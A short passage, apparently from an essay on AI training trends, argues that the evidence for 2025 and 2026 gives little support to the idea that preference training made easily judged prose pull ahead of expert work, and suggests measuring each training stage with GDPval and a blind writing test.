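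The fifth premise therefore has little support for 2025 and 2026. Developers kept using preference training, but prose did not pull further ahead of expert work, and in some of OpenAI's models it got worse by lay readers' standards. Any advantage that easily judged work gained from raters was smaller than the combined effect of automatic checks, paid experts and commercial priorities. These effects can't be measured separately from the trends, because the companies' announcements give scores only for finished models. A developer could learn more by running GDPval and a blind writing test on one model before and after each stage of training, as the Olmo team did with standard benchmarks.
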